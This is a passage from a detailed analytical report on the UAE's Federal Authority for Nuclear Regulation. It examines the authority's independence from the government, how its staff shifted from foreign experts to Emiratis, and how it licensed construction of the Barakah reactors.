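The Cabinet cannot dismiss a board member merely for an unwelcome vote. Article 13 allows dismissal only for incapacity, certain criminal convictions, breaches of the conditions of membership, misconduct, mismanagement, or conduct against FANR's interests. The last ground is open to interpretation, and the Cabinet can also replace a member when their three-year term ends.

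FANR formally has financial independence and its board adopts its budget, but the government had more influence than this suggests, at least in the early years. The IAEA's reviewers found that the government set general objectives for three years at a time. FANR then costed its plans and asked the finance department to approve them, and the department examined the budget "in some detail". Finance ministries in many countries review budgets this way, but a government that disliked a regulator's decisions could use the process to leave it short of inspectors.

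FANR now gets most of its money from licence holders. It began collecting fees in January 2015, ranging from AED 1,500 for a dental X-ray machine to AED 10,000 for a linear accelerator, Nuclear Engineering International reported. By 2020 fees provided more than 90 percent of its budget, and the government paid the rest. FANR therefore relies less on an annual grant and more on the industry it regulates, in which Barakah is by far the largest installation. But the operator has little opportunity to exploit this, because the Cabinet approves the fees and the operator cannot reduce them after a bad inspection.

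At the end of each year, the chairman reports to the Minister of Presidential Affairs (Article 11). The IAEA's reviewers saw no conflict of interest because that ministry coordinates the government's work and does not run energy policy. A July 2025 copy of the law on the government's portal omits this duty to report. The English versions differ in many small ways, so the omission may not mean the duty has ended.

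### Did the reviewers find it independent?

The IAEA's standard for a regulator is "effective independence", which means that it can make decisions without undue pressure, though it need not be completely separate from its government. The 2011 reviewers interviewed staff at both FANR and ENEC, compared FANR with regulators elsewhere, and judged its effective independence to be "high and satisfactory". In another passage, they added that this was their view as far as they could assess the situation.

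ENEC wanted to pour the first concrete in July 2012 and begin commercial operation in May 2017, and the government clearly wanted the plant. The reviewers therefore asked whether FANR could hire and train people quickly enough to keep up, and how others would react to a delay if it could not, or if it was not convinced that the plant was safe. FANR's managers replied that they would not compromise safety to keep ENEC on schedule. They also gave the reviewers evidence that FANR was acting independently of the plan, and a board representative supported them.

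The reviewers called their own questions hypothetical. No dispute had yet tested the managers' answer, and any regulator would probably have given the same one. Later events offer some support for that answer, since FANR did not license the first reactor to operate until February 2020, almost three years after the date ENEC had targeted for commercial operation.

Hamad Al Kaabi, the board's deputy chairman, met the IAEA's reviewers to discuss the board. He was also the UAE's ambassador to the IAEA. The law allowed him to hold both posts because diplomacy is not a regulated activity, but he represented both the government and the regulator that was supposed to be independent of it.

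### The state on both sides

Abu Dhabi controls the operator through ENEC, while FANR is a federal body. The two governments are formally separate, but the same person leads both. Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan signed the nuclear law as president of the UAE, and three months later he created ENEC by decree as ruler of Abu Dhabi. His successor, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, also holds both offices.

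A regulator can be strong even when the state owns the operator. France and South Korea also have state-owned nuclear operators, and their regulators have sometimes kept reactors shut at great expense. But in those countries, opposition politicians, newspapers, courts and campaign groups can all challenge a regulator that seems too friendly to the operator.

The UAE has far fewer outside critics. It bans political parties, its Federal National Council can advise on laws but not pass them, and the authorities restrict both the press and independent associations. A local journalist who investigated whether FANR had licensed a reactor too early would take a serious personal risk. The nuclear law also bars board members, even after they leave, from taking a public position on matters that have come before the board, unless the board consents (Article 12).

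This makes FANR's own openness more important. Article 9 requires it to publish every licence, the reasons for each decision, summaries of inspection findings, and all penalties. But the same article lets FANR withhold anything it considers confidential or unduly harmful to someone, as well as technical or commercial details that the operator has classified as proprietary. The reviewers were satisfied with FANR's communication and noted that it had issued 43 press releases since March 2010, though FANR chooses what its press releases cover.

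FANR also consults the public on draft regulations, and the UAE invites foreign specialists to review its work. In 2011 FANR was setting up an international group to advise its board on nuclear safety. Such advisers understand reactors better than most journalists or politicians do and have professional reputations to protect. They partly substitute for domestic critics, but the board decides which questions the group considers.

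### No appeal outside the board

If FANR refuses a company a licence, or grants one with conditions the company doesn't want, the company can ask for a review under Article 28. The request goes to the board, which made the original decision. The IAEA's reviewers found no way to appeal to a court or another outside body, and no way for anyone else affected by a licence to challenge it. They suggested that the government and FANR create an independent way to challenge decisions, or clarify the process if one already existed.

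The lack of an appeal helps safety in one way, because an operator cannot take the regulator to court every time it orders an expensive repair. ENEC probably needs an appeal less than most companies do, since its owner can complain at the highest level of government. People outside the industry lose more from not having one. In the United States, people who live near a proposed plant can ask for a hearing on its licence and then challenge the outcome in a federal court. The UAE's nuclear law gives people near Barakah no similar right.

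The IAEA announced that a team returning in 2015 had concluded that FANR had addressed 43 of the 48 findings from 2011. But in October 2020, the United Arab Emirates still told the other members of the treaty on used fuel and radioactive waste that FANR's licensing decisions "are not subject to any external review". The statement appears in a paragraph about FANR's independence, so the government seems to regard the lack of review as a strength. The July 2025 copy of the law still sends appeals to the board. A federal court might accept a case under general administrative law, but the government's description gives little reason to expect it.

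### The appointment of June 2026

Al Kaabi became FANR's director general in June 2026, appointed by Sheikh Mohamed through a federal decree, according to *UAE President appoints Hamad Al Kaabi as Director General* (Al Amir, 2026). Under the 2009 law, however, the board appoints the director general (Articles 11 and 14). It did so in 2009, choosing William Travers after the Cabinet named the board, according to MEED's *Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed issues nuclear decree* (2009).

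The law does not appear to have changed by 2025. The July 2025 copy still gives the board the power to make the appointment. The UAE Cabinet's *List of Administrative Penalties*, the 2025 resolution on fines, cites the nuclear law in its preamble without the words "as amended", which it adds to two of the other laws listed there. The law could have been amended later, in the eleven months before the appointment, but no published text shows an amendment.

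The decree may have other explanations. The board may have chosen Al Kaabi and the president then confirmed the choice, although the announcement did not mention the board. Or the president may have relied on the constitution, which lets him appoint senior federal officials by decree. He uses this power to appoint the undersecretaries who run ministries, so the decree may simply reflect how the UAE now fills its top posts. But the constitution requires such appointments to conform to federal law, so it does not obviously override the board's role.

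The difference matters because the president also rules the emirate that owns the plant. A director general chosen by the board depends on the board for the job, but if the president makes the choice, the director general may reasonably think the president can also dismiss them. Article 16 limits the reasons for replacing a director general, but one English version lists "requirements of public interest" among them, which could cover almost anything. The July 2025 copy omits that ground.

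Al Kaabi's experience counts in his favour. He had been deputy chairman since FANR began and had represented the UAE at the IAEA since April 2008, so he knew the regulator and its international obligations well. He took over within weeks of the drone strike on Barakah, when a newcomer would have been at a disadvantage.

The same experience also raises a question about independence, because the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires separation between regulators and promoters. Besides his post at the IAEA, Al Kaabi was the government's special representative for international nuclear cooperation, and Al Amir says he was personally involved in "all key milestones" of the nuclear programme. Al Kaabi never ran ENEC, and working with the IAEA on safety and safeguards is different from promoting reactors. But he spent 18 years helping the programme succeed, and he may one day have to recommend that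 the board shut part of it down.

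## Who staffed the regulator, and how did Emiratis take over?

Al Kaabi is the first Emirati to run FANR's staff. An American held the post first, followed by a physicist with Swedish and Finnish citizenship. Foreigners also did most of the senior technical work in the early years, as the UAE had planned. In August 2010 the UAE Government told the other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety that FANR was recruiting a core team of experienced foreign specialists to perform all its functions while it trained Emiratis for the key areas. In the long term, Emiratis would provide the expertise, with support from foreigners.

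By February 2026 Emiratis made up 79 percent of the regulator's staff, according to Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). But that figure covers all staff, accountants as well as reactor physicists, so it doesn't show who makes the difficult technical judgements.

### The people FANR hired first

William Travers began work on the UAE's nuclear regulator, FANR, in 2008, a year before the law that created it. According to MEED's *William Travers* (2013), he started at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a radiological physicist and led its staff as executive director for operations from 1998 to 2004. He also represented the NRC on the IAEA commission for safety standards, and he was working at the IAEA in Vienna before he moved to Abu Dhabi. He therefore knew both the American and international rules, and FANR drew on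 both.

Christer Viktorsson, his successor, had been deputy head of the Swedish nuclear regulator for ten years. He had also worked for the IAEA and for the Nuclear Energy Agency, a group of mostly rich countries with nuclear industries. He first joined FANR in 2009 as deputy director general for operations, to coordinate the early work on its rules (NRC, *Christer Viktorsson*). He later left, and the board brought him back as director general from 1 June 2015, according to the state news agency WAM (2015). He stayed for about 11 years, during which FANR licensed all four reactors to operate.

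FANR had 17 staff in 2009. In a talk for the IAEA's online seminar *Governing New Nuclear Power Programmes* (2021), Viktorsson said FANR had to move quickly because by the end of 2009 ENEC had already chosen a Korean design that was under construction in Korea. FANR hired key staff with long experience of regulation, plant operation and the technical disciplines. They could write the first regulations, set up a licensing system and direct the contractors who helped review the application.

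FANR had no time to train graduates for this work. A safety reviewer has to notice what an applicant has left out, which is hard for someone who has never seen a weak application.

A second group came from inside the UAE. FANR took over the staff of the old radiation directorate, as the law provided, and hired other people who already worked in radiation protection in the country. These specialists knew the hospitals, oil companies and ministries that FANR had to deal with, but they had not worked on power reactors. Most of them were still at FANR when the IAEA's reviewers visited in December 2011. At that time, FANR had 29 people in its radiation safety department and 27 in nuclear safety.

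The third group consisted of young Emiratis with science degrees and no relevant experience. FANR hired them to learn the job from the foreigners.

FANR had about 100 staff by August 2010 and 128 by September 2011. It planned to have more than 220 by the end of 2012 and signed up international recruitment agencies to find them. That meant hiring at least six people a month for 15 months, on top of replacing anyone who left. FANR still had only 241 staff in 2018, so it either missed the target or barely grew after reaching it. The reviewers noticed many vacancies but judged staffing adequate for the work at the time, as long as contractors helped with nuclear safety.

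### Getting 22 nationalities to work alike

The foreign specialists of 2011 came from 22 countries, so the staff could compare several ways of regulating a reactor and did not have to copy any one country's. But this variety could also leave an operator unsure what FANR wanted. American inspectors are used to checking a plant against detailed rules, while British inspectors expect the operator to make its own case that the plant is safe.

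FANR therefore wrote down how to do nearly everything, from reviewing an application to filing a document, in what it called an integrated management system. Its senior managers met about three times a month to work on it. Viktorsson later listed this among the lessons of FANR's early years, because it helped staff do things "the FANR way". The reviewers praised FANR for starting early, though many procedures were unfinished when they visited. Written procedures also help when people leave, because their successors can see how they worked.

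FANR also created the post of chief scientist, because procedures cannot settle disagreements between experts. When specialists strongly disagreed or the evidence conflicted, the chief scientist would collect the facts and opinions and propose an answer to the director general. The chief scientist had no staff to manage, which should have made it easier to be impartial between departments.

### Why the foreigners were "a vulnerability"

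The reviewers thought FANR had recruited very good people. They called the expatriates a temporary solution, but described the high proportion of them as "a vulnerability". They separately warned FANR to monitor whether it had enough experts in key areas, so that it did not depend too much on a few individuals. If a regulator's only earthquake specialist leaves, the regulator may be unable to judge part of a licence application for months.

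Foreign staff can leave for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a child starting school at home, but they can also all want to leave at once. The reviewers suggested targets for developing Emiratis who could regulate "in all potential circumstances". They did not specify the circumstances, but war is an obvious one, and the drone strike of May 2026 made it less hypothetical.

Foreigners may also find it harder to stand up to the government. A residence permit in the UAE usually depends on having a job there, so an expatriate who loses a post may have to leave the country. But an expatriate near the end of a long career abroad has a professional reputation to protect and may care less about promotion in Abu Dhabi. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and it probably differs from person to person.

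The reviewers wrote that full Emiratisation of FANR's staff was "not a realistic or even desirable target", because access to foreign expertise was valuable in itself. The UAE has one nuclear plant, with one design and one operator, so an engineer who has worked only there has seen a narrow range of faults. A colleague who spent 20 years inspecting French or American reactors has probably seen problems that Barakah has not had yet. The reviewers did want Emiratis to hold more of the high-level technical posts, at a pace that did not endanger safety, and they proposed a long-term target for a "reasonable percentage" of Emiratis at every level.

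FANR seems to have accepted this advice. In its 2020 report on used fuel and radioactive waste, the United Arab Emirates described a plan to move Emiratis into increasingly responsible positions while keeping "an appropriate cadre of international experts", but it did not say how large that cadre should be.

### Did people stay?

FANR's press briefings and the staffing pages of the 2020 report give no figures for pay, contract length or turnover, but the report allows a rough estimate of turnover. FANR's staff grew by eight, from 241 in 2018 to 249 in October 2020, but it hired 28 people between October 2018 and July 2020. About 20 people must therefore have left over roughly two years, or 4 to 5 percent of the staff a year.

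Nine of the 28 recruits were foreign, but the number of foreign staff stayed at about 82, so about nine foreigners left, or perhaps 5 or 6 percent a year. These estimates could be off by a few people because the dates do not match exactly and the number of foreign staff was calculated from rounded percentages. The pandemic also made it harder to change jobs in 2020. Still, the estimates do not suggest that foreign staff were leaving in large numbers when the first reactor started.

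### From scholarship to inspector's card

The government estimated that the whole nuclear programme would need 2,300 qualified people by 2020. Most of them would work at the plant, and ENEC expected Koreans to make up 50 to 75 percent of its operators for at least the first ten years. FANR and ENEC therefore wanted the same small supply of Emirati engineers, and they recruited students together. If they had bid against each other, ENEC, as the operator of a $20 billion plant, would probably have won.

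**Scholarships.** In 2009 FANR, ENEC and Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi launched a scholarship programme for Emiratis in mechanical, electrical and nuclear engineering. All three sat on the panel that chose the students, who went to universities in the United States, France and the United Kingdom. In August 2010, 38 trainees were studying for bachelor's and master's degrees overseas. By December 2011, the partners were supporting 166 students at home and abroad.

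Khalifa University opened a nuclear engineering department in September 2010. It offers a minor for other engineering students, a master's degree and a doctorate. According to a talk in the same IAEA seminar, the department had graduated 31 undergraduates, 39 master's students and three doctoral students by September 2020. That is only 73 people in ten years, so the country still relied heavily on foreign universities and on-the-job training.

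In return for the scholarship, students had to work for FANR or ENEC for five years. They could choose between the two, depending on which jobs were available, and the terms were comparable. The IAEA's reviewers listed this as a good practice because it helped spread skills across the nuclear sector. In many industries, the regulator loses its best people to the companies it regulates because they pay more. Comparable terms at least removed that problem at the start of graduates' careers.

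The arrangement has two weaknesses. Five years is short in an industry where projects last decades. A graduate who joined FANR in 2012 could have left in 2017, nearly three years before FANR licensed the first reactor to operate. The shared scheme also means a FANR inspector and a manager at the plant may have been friends since university. Such friendships are hard to avoid in a small profession, but they make clear conflict-of-interest rules more important.

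FANR assigned each young Emirati recruit to an experienced employee, and the two worked from a plan that listed the recruit's tasks and courses and the length of each phase. Mentoring may be the most important step, because much of a regulator's skill is knowing which answers to distrust, and that is difficult to teach in a classroom. It also takes time from the employees with the most urgent work.

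In January 2016 FANR added a more formal course, the Developee Engineers and Physicists Programme, for new graduates in science and engineering. Over 53 weeks, trainees study the basics of nuclear engineering and radiation, then work in each of FANR's four technical departments: nuclear safety, nuclear security, radiation safety and safeguards. About 30 people had graduated by April 2021. FANR started a similar programme for lawyers in 2019.

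**Further study.** FANR also sends employees back to university or on long courses. The United Arab Emirates gave these figures in 2020:

| Institution | Course | FANR staff |
|---|---|---|
| Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology | Master's in nuclear safety | 5 |
| Liverpool John Moores University, UK | Risk and safety management | 14 (8 master's degrees, 6 certificates) |
| University of Surrey, UK | Master's in radiation and environmental protection | 1 |
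| Khalifa University | Master's or doctorate in the nuclear field | 3 then studying |
| Gulf Nuclear Energy Infrastructure Institute | Four-month course in safety, security and safeguards | 37 over five years |

The Gulf Nuclear Energy Infrastructure Institute is a joint project of Khalifa University and two American partners, Sandia National Laboratories and Texas A&M University. It has taught far more of FANR's staff than any of the degree programmes, but its four-month course covers three subjects and can only introduce each one.

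**Placements with other regulators.** In 2010 FANR signed arrangements that included training with the NRC and with the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, which does the technical reviews for South Korea's regulator. The Korean institute was especially useful because it had already reviewed the reactor design the UAE was buying. Its specialists helped FANR's inspectors check factories that made parts for Barakah. The 2011 reviewers noted that the Korean reactors on which Barakah is based would start up first, so FANR could watch their tests before overseeing Barakah's. They urged FANR to plan early because inspectors for this phase take a long time to train.

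**Inspector qualification.** In 2011 a future inspector took two weeks of inspection training, then three days with the Ministry of Justice on the legal side of the job, such as collecting evidence. A committee then reviewed the candidate's qualifications and practical experience, interviewed the candidate and explained the code of conduct. The inspector received an identity card only after these steps.

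Two and a half weeks of courses do not make anyone an expert on reactors, so the value of the card depends on how strictly the committee judged experience. FANR later wrote formal qualification standards for inspectors, for the specialists who assess safety documents and for its emergency staff. By October 2020 it had certified 82 inspectors, 27 of them women. The inspectors made up about a third of the staff, and many probably inspected hospitals and industrial firms, either in addition to the plant or instead of it.

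Three senior Emiratis went further and qualified as senior reactor operators, who direct the work in a reactor's control room. This training is unusually demanding for regulators, but it makes them much harder to mislead about what operators can do in an emergency.

### How the staff changed

The table combines figures from official reports and press briefings. The figures for 2009 and April 2021 come from Viktorsson's talk for the IAEA, those for 2010 from the UAE Government, those for 2011 from the IAEA's reviewers, and those for 2020 from the United Arab Emirates. The 2018 figures come from FANR's annual report, as reported by Emirates 24|7. The rest come from Viktorsson (2021), in *Emirati Nuclear Experts leading UAE's future nuclear energy*, from Rasheed, in *76% of UAE's nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*, and from Aletihad. The numbers in the last two columns come from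 multiplying the total by the Emirati share, so they may be off by a person or two.

| Date | Staff | Emirati share | Emiratis (approx.) | Foreigners (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 17 | – | – | – |
| August 2010 | About 100 | – | – | – |
| September 2011 | 128 | 53% | 68 | 60 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | 159 | 82 |
| October 2020 | 249 | 67% | 167 | 82 |
| April 2021 | 245 | 68% | 167 | 78 |
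| September 2021 | Over 245 | 72% | 176 | 69 |
| Early 2025 | 254 | 76% | 193 | 61 |
| February 2026 | 245 | 79% | 194 | 51 |

Emiratis were already a slight majority of FANR's staff in 2011, when the regulator was two years old and most of its Emirati employees were beginners. Headcount is therefore not a reliable measure of how far Emiratis had taken over the work, since none of the new graduates could yet have reviewed a reactor alone.

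Between 2011 and 2020 FANR added about 99 Emiratis and 22 foreigners. Because it was growing, it could raise the Emirati share without dismissing foreign staff. The number of foreigners peaked around 2018 to 2020, when FANR was deciding whether the first reactor could operate and most needed experienced reviewers.

After 2020 the total hardly changed. FANR gained another 27 or so Emiratis by 2026 and lost about 31 foreigners, so Emiratis were now replacing foreigners. Between the two most recent rows, about a year apart, the Emirati share rose from 76 to 79 percent only because the number of foreigners fell from about 61 to 51. The number of Emiratis stayed at about 193, which is both 76 percent of 254 and 79 percent of 245.

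The fall may be harmless, because a regulator needs fewer reviewers once it has finished licensing, and FANR issued its last operating licence for Barakah in November 2023. FANR lost little if the ten were contract specialists who had finished their work, but a lot if they included its best expert on, say, reactor accidents. Emiratisation is a strategic goal of the government, and FANR reports the Emirati share of its staff at its annual briefings. That share would have risen by the same amount whichever foreigners left, so it is a poor measure of whether the regulator is getting better.

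### Which jobs do Emiratis hold?

In September 2021, FANR had about 176 Emirati employees. Viktorsson wrote that 79 Emiratis worked in nuclear safety, security, non-proliferation and radiation safety, so more than half worked in other areas. This gives some support to the suspicion that Emiratis fill the offices for human resources, finance and public relations while foreigners do the engineering.

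But even then, foreigners can't have done most of the specialist work. FANR employed only about 69 foreigners, and if all of them had worked in those same fields, Emiratis would still have made up 53 percent of the specialists.

Aletihad reported more favourable figures for February 2026, with 73 percent of Emirati staff, or about 141 people, in "technical roles". If all of the roughly 51 remaining foreigners were also technical staff, Emiratis would make up about 73 percent of the technical workforce. If some of the foreigners were lawyers or accountants, the Emirati share would be higher.

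The figures for the two years are probably not comparable. Going from 79 specialists to 141 would mean adding 62 in less than five years, even though the total number of Emiratis rose by only about 18. Some people may have moved from administrative to technical jobs, but more likely "technical" is a broader category that includes, for example, laboratory or computer staff. The 2026 figure therefore shows that Emiratis do most of FANR's technical work, broadly defined, but not how many of them can assess a reactor.

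The figure for inspectors is better evidence, because an inspector has a defined job and a formal qualification. According to FANR, 78 percent of its nuclear inspectors were Emirati in February 2026, almost the same as their share of the whole staff. So Emiratis are not concentrated in support jobs. FANR had qualified more than 90 inspectors by then, but that total includes everyone it had ever qualified, some of them in fields other than nuclear plants.

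The information about senior posts is older and less clear. Viktorsson wrote in 2021 that "43% of Emiratis are holding leadership position". He probably meant that Emiratis held 43 percent of the leadership posts, because the literal reading would give about 76 Emirati leaders in an organisation of 245 people, and FANR's leadership programme had assessed only 40 directors, managers and possible successors since 2019. If so, foreigners, who made up 28 percent of the staff, still held 57 percent of the leadership posts 12 years after FANR began.

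This is roughly what one would expect, because people who joined as new graduates in 2010 or 2011 had about ten years' experience by then, enough to run a team but not always a department. Several more years have passed and dozens of foreigners have since left, so the Emirati share of senior posts has probably risen. The top post went to an Emirati, Al Kaabi, only in 2026. He came from FANR's board and the diplomatic service, so his appointment is little evidence either way about whether the training path produces leaders.

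### How much expertise has passed to Emiratis?

Jamila Alsuwaidi's career suggests how long the transfer takes. She worked on the medical use of radiation as a physicist at the Ministry of Health for more than ten years before joining FANR in 2010. According to NRC's *Jamila Khamis Alsuwaidi*, she was the first Emirati with a master's degree in nuclear physics. She later earned a second master's degree, in risk and safety management, became the first Emirati woman to receive a doctorate in nuclear engineering at Khalifa University, and qualified as a senior reactor operator.

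Alsuwaidi, an Emirati, led FANR's technical review of Barakah's probabilistic risk assessment, the part of the plant's safety case that identifies combinations of failures that could damage a reactor and estimates how likely each one is. Leading that review is expert work. The assessment is among the hardest parts of the safety case to check, because a small change in an assumption, such as how often two pumps fail together, can greatly change the result. In May 2026 the NRC still listed her as an acting manager, as well as a mentor to FANR's trainees.

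But she was already an experienced scientist when she arrived, unlike most of the Emiratis FANR hired. A graduate who joined in 2011 had about 15 years' experience by 2026, whereas Viktorsson had more than 35 when he became director general. In that time the graduate could have followed four reactors from construction through testing to full operation, which few people of the same age in America or Europe have had the chance to do. But all four reactors have the same design and the same operator, and none has had a serious accident.

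FANR also tries to capture what foreigners know before they leave. It identifies employees who have critical knowledge that others lack, and plans how each will pass it on to a particular colleague. It interviews people who resign, partly for the same purpose. In 2020 this work was still under way, and FANR was revising its method for identifying the people whose departure would harm it most. Such plans can preserve the reasons for a past decision or the name of the right person to call in Seoul, but they are less good at preserving judgement, so the years that Emiratis and foreigners spend working side by side matter more.

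FANR's use of contractors is another sign of how much it can do alone. Contractors supplied about half of the effort in its first construction review. In April 2021 Viktorsson told the IAEA seminar that FANR had become independent of contractors in licensing and inspection. Six months earlier, though, the government had reported that FANR kept a contractor to support inspections, safety assessments and training as needed. Mature regulators also hire contractors, and "independent" probably meant that FANR could do its normal work without them.

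The training path appears to have worked for inspection and much of the technical review. Emiratis carry out most inspections, and at least one has led a review that FANR would have given to a foreigner in 2011. The evidence is weaker for the most senior technical posts. The latest figure is five years old and suggests that foreigners still held most of them at the time. Nearly all of these numbers come from FANR, which has good reason to present the programme as a success. FANR could resolve most of the remaining doubts by publishing how many managers and senior specialists in its nuclear safety department are Emirati, and how many of its specialisms depend on one person.

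## How did a new regulator license four reactors?

On 27 December 2010 ENEC applied to build the first two reactors at Barakah. The application was about 9,000 pages long, and FANR had about 30 people who could review it. They finished in less than 19 months, partly because FANR borrowed rules from the IAEA and the United States, used an earlier safety review from South Korea, and had help from foreign analysts.

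### Three smaller licences first

FANR had already given ENEC three licences in 2010. The first, to select a site, took 26 days from application to approval. It let ENEC study possible sites but did not approve any of them. The UAE's nuclear law requires such a licence, though the IAEA notes that few countries do. FANR had no regulation on the subject yet, so it told ENEC in a letter what to submit. It did the same for the next two licences.

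The second licence let ENEC prepare the site, for example by building roads, as long as the work did not affect nuclear safety. FANR held no public hearings.

The third, the "limited construction licence", was in practice a licence to manufacture components. A reactor vessel takes years to make, so a builder who waits for the full construction licence before ordering one loses that time. ENEC asked to start on 13 items, including the reactor vessels, steam generators and coolant pumps. FANR sent two requests for more information, about industrial codes and quality assurance, and issued the licence 11 weeks after the application.

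The Korean manufacturer Doosan could therefore work on the most important parts of the plant before FANR had judged the design. If FANR had later refused the construction licence, ENEC would have been left with very expensive parts and no permission to build the plant. ENEC accepted that risk, but the early work also meant that a refusal would waste more money.

### From application to board decision

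Most of the construction application was a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the plant and presents calculations of how it would behave in normal operation and in accidents. ENEC adapted this report from the one for Shin-Kori 3 and 4, the Korean reference plant. ENEC says it hired outside consultants to check the application before submitting it.

FANR divided the review into seven technical packages. A FANR employee led each one, with a counterpart from a contractor. Reviewers who found a gap drafted a request for additional information, which the FANR lead approved, changed or rejected. ENEC then had to answer in writing. FANR also met ENEC every week and invited ENEC and KEPCO to some of its technical workshops, but it settled issues only through the written exchange. This gave later inspectors a record of what ENEC had promised.

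When FANR issued the licence, Nuclear Engineering International reported that FANR had asked ENEC almost 2,000 questions, or about one for every four or five pages of the application. Some required new data and others only clearer wording. A later article in the same magazine reported 1,600 questions to ENEC and another 1,100 to the Korean regulator.

FANR's staff then wrote a safety evaluation report of more than 2,500 pages, covering 223 review areas. The board approved the licence on 17 July 2012. FANR said it had published the evaluation, but according to the later article, only the executive summary was public.

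The approval left several matters open. *FANR Licencing/Inspection of the Construction of a Nuclear Facility in the UAE* (Viktorsson, 2012) called it "conditional acceptance" because ENEC still had to submit further evidence that some technical solutions met FANR's requirements. ENEC wanted to use a different type of concrete in the containment, the thick building around the reactor. Its analysis of severe accidents had missing information, inconsistent data and problems validating computer codes. FANR also wanted to recheck whether certain valves and supports could withstand an earthquake.

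Settling some details during construction is normal, and the licence did not allow ENEC to operate the reactors. But a mistake is much harder to fix once the concrete has set. FANR licensed construction of units 3 and 4, which have the same design, in September 2014.

### Rules from the IAEA and the United States

FANR based its regulations on IAEA standards and American practice. It also wrote 21 instructions for its reviewers, one for each main part of the safety analysis report. Each instruction listed the FANR rules that applied to that part and referred to the NRC's review manual. Where the manual conflicted with FANR's rules, FANR's rules took priority.

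The American material suited the Korean reactor, the APR1400, because its design derives from the American System 80+. South Korea's nuclear rules also resemble those of the United States, and the IAEA's reviewers thought this similarity had greatly helped FANR write a full set of rules quickly. FANR would probably have needed longer if ENEC had bought a reactor designed to French or Russian rules.

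### The Korean review

Before ENEC applied, Viktorsson wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that FANR "cannot delegate its responsibility" to another regulator. But FANR could use the earlier review by the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) and concentrate on the most important issues.

FANR sorted the sections of the safety analysis report into two groups. It relied mainly on the Korean review for a section only if all of these were true:

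- ENEC had supplied enough information.
- The Korean requirements were consistent with FANR's.
- KINS had clearly explained the technical basis for its conclusions.
- Neither the design nor the way of operating it differed from the reference plant in a way that mattered for safety.

FANR reviewed everything else in detail itself. It also did this for new technology, for anything that contributed significantly to the plant's overall risk, and for topics where new evidence had emerged since the Korean approval. FANR relied on KINS for about 60 percent of the sections and independently reviewed about 40 percent. These percentages count sections rather than effort, and the independent reviews must have taken longer on average.

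The IAEA dates the report that approved this division to 7 December 2010, nearly three weeks before ENEC applied. If the date is right, FANR must have worked from drafts or Korean documents, and could only have guessed whether ENEC's final paperwork would be good enough.

Many of the independent reviews concerned changes for local conditions. Nuclear Engineering International's later article lists the main ones:

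| Local condition or rule | Change from the Korean plant |
|---|---|
| Warmer seawater | Larger condenser and cooling-water channels, and more powerful backup generators |
| Discharged water may be at most 5°C warmer than the sea | A bypass that mixes in extra seawater |
| Sandstorms and dust | Sand traps, separators and filters on the ventilation |
| Corrosive soil | Plastic instead of iron for buried fire-water pipes |
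| Electricity grid at 50 hertz instead of 60 | Turbine speed of 1,500 instead of 1,800 revolutions a minute, and modified reactor coolant pumps |
| Plant must withstand the impact of a large airliner | Thicker walls for the containment and auxiliary buildings |

Some of these changes affect safety more than they might seem to. For example, a pump motor normally turns more slowly on a 50-hertz supply than on Korea's 60-hertz supply. The coolant pumps push water through the reactor core to remove heat, so a reviewer cannot assume that the Korean flow calculations still apply.

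### How much work did contractors do?

FANR hired three consortia of technical support organisations, outside bodies that a regulator pays for specialist analysis:

- Baynuna Nuclear Energy Services of Abu Dhabi, with the American firms Information Systems Laboratories and Chesapeake Nuclear Services
- Numark Associates of the United States, AMEC NSS of Canada, TÜV Nord of Germany and VTT of Finland
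- Riskaudit, which brought in the French institute IRSN and its German counterpart GRS

Several of them also worked for the regulators in their own countries, so they knew how to write an application and how to find weaknesses in one.

According to the IAEA, the contracts provided about 18 person-years of work, half of the total review effort. The whole review would therefore have taken about 36 person-years, the equivalent of 24 people working full-time for 18 months, 12 of them from FANR. This is consistent with a department of about 30 reviewers who also had other duties.

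In July 2012, FANR gave a much higher figure, saying that more than 200 of its staff and outside experts had spent over 150 person-years on the review. That would mean about 100 people working full-time for 18 months. More than 200 people could have taken part even if the lower total is right, since 36 person-years shared among 200 people is about two months each. But the 150 person-years are hard to explain. Even if 40 FANR specialists had done nothing else for 18 months, they would have supplied only 60 person-years. The contractors would have had to supply the other 90, five times what their contracts provided for. FANR may have added contracts after the IAEA's visit or counted related work. The lower figure is probably a better guide to the core technical review, though it was estimated before the review ended.

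### Who made the final judgement?

Contractors drafted much of the safety evaluation report. The FANR lead for each package then reviewed the drafts, FANR's staff took responsibility for the final text, and its board decided on the licence.

Relying on contractors only works if the regulator's staff can tell when a contractor is wrong. The IAEA calls such a regulator an "intelligent customer", and its reviewers were satisfied that FANR was one. They had more doubts about inspections, where FANR had no explicit procedure for supervising its consultants and judging their work.

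A contractor might also have worked for KEPCO or hope to work for ENEC. FANR required bidders to identify possible conflicts of interest, and its standard contract obliged contractors to disclose any new ones immediately. But this clause relied on the contractor's honesty and did not specify what would happen after a disclosure. Few firms can analyse a reactor accident, and many of them have clients in the industry, so a ban on all such ties would have left FANR with few contractors to choose from.

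### Fukushima

In March 2011, less than three months into the review, a tsunami disabled the backup power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. On 4 July, FANR wrote to ENEC, telling it to assess Barakah using the method of the European "stress tests". These tests assess how a plant would respond to events beyond those it was designed for, such as the failure of all its usual power supplies.

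ENEC submitted its assessment on 31 December 2011. It found no design deficiencies but proposed improvements. The UAE government's *UAE National Report to the Second CNS Extraordinary Meeting* (2012) lists them, including watertight doors, connections for mobile generators, and ways to pump in water from outside to cool the steam generators and the used-fuel pool. ENEC also planned to extend battery life from 8 to 16 hours and to let reactors share backup generators.

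According to World Nuclear News' *Construction under way at Barakah*, FANR included the assessment in its review of the construction licence and concluded that the improved plant would have a "substantial margin" beyond its design requirements. Barakah had an advantage over existing plants because ENEC could make the changes before the buildings went up. But many of the changes were still only commitments when FANR issued the licence, and most resembled those planned for the Korean reference plant.

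### The forged Korean certificates

In November 2012, four months after FANR licensed construction, South Korea's nuclear operator revealed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts. The next year, Korean investigators found forged test results for safety-related control cables. Shin-Kori 3 and 4, Barakah's reference plant, also had such cables, and replacing them delayed the plant.

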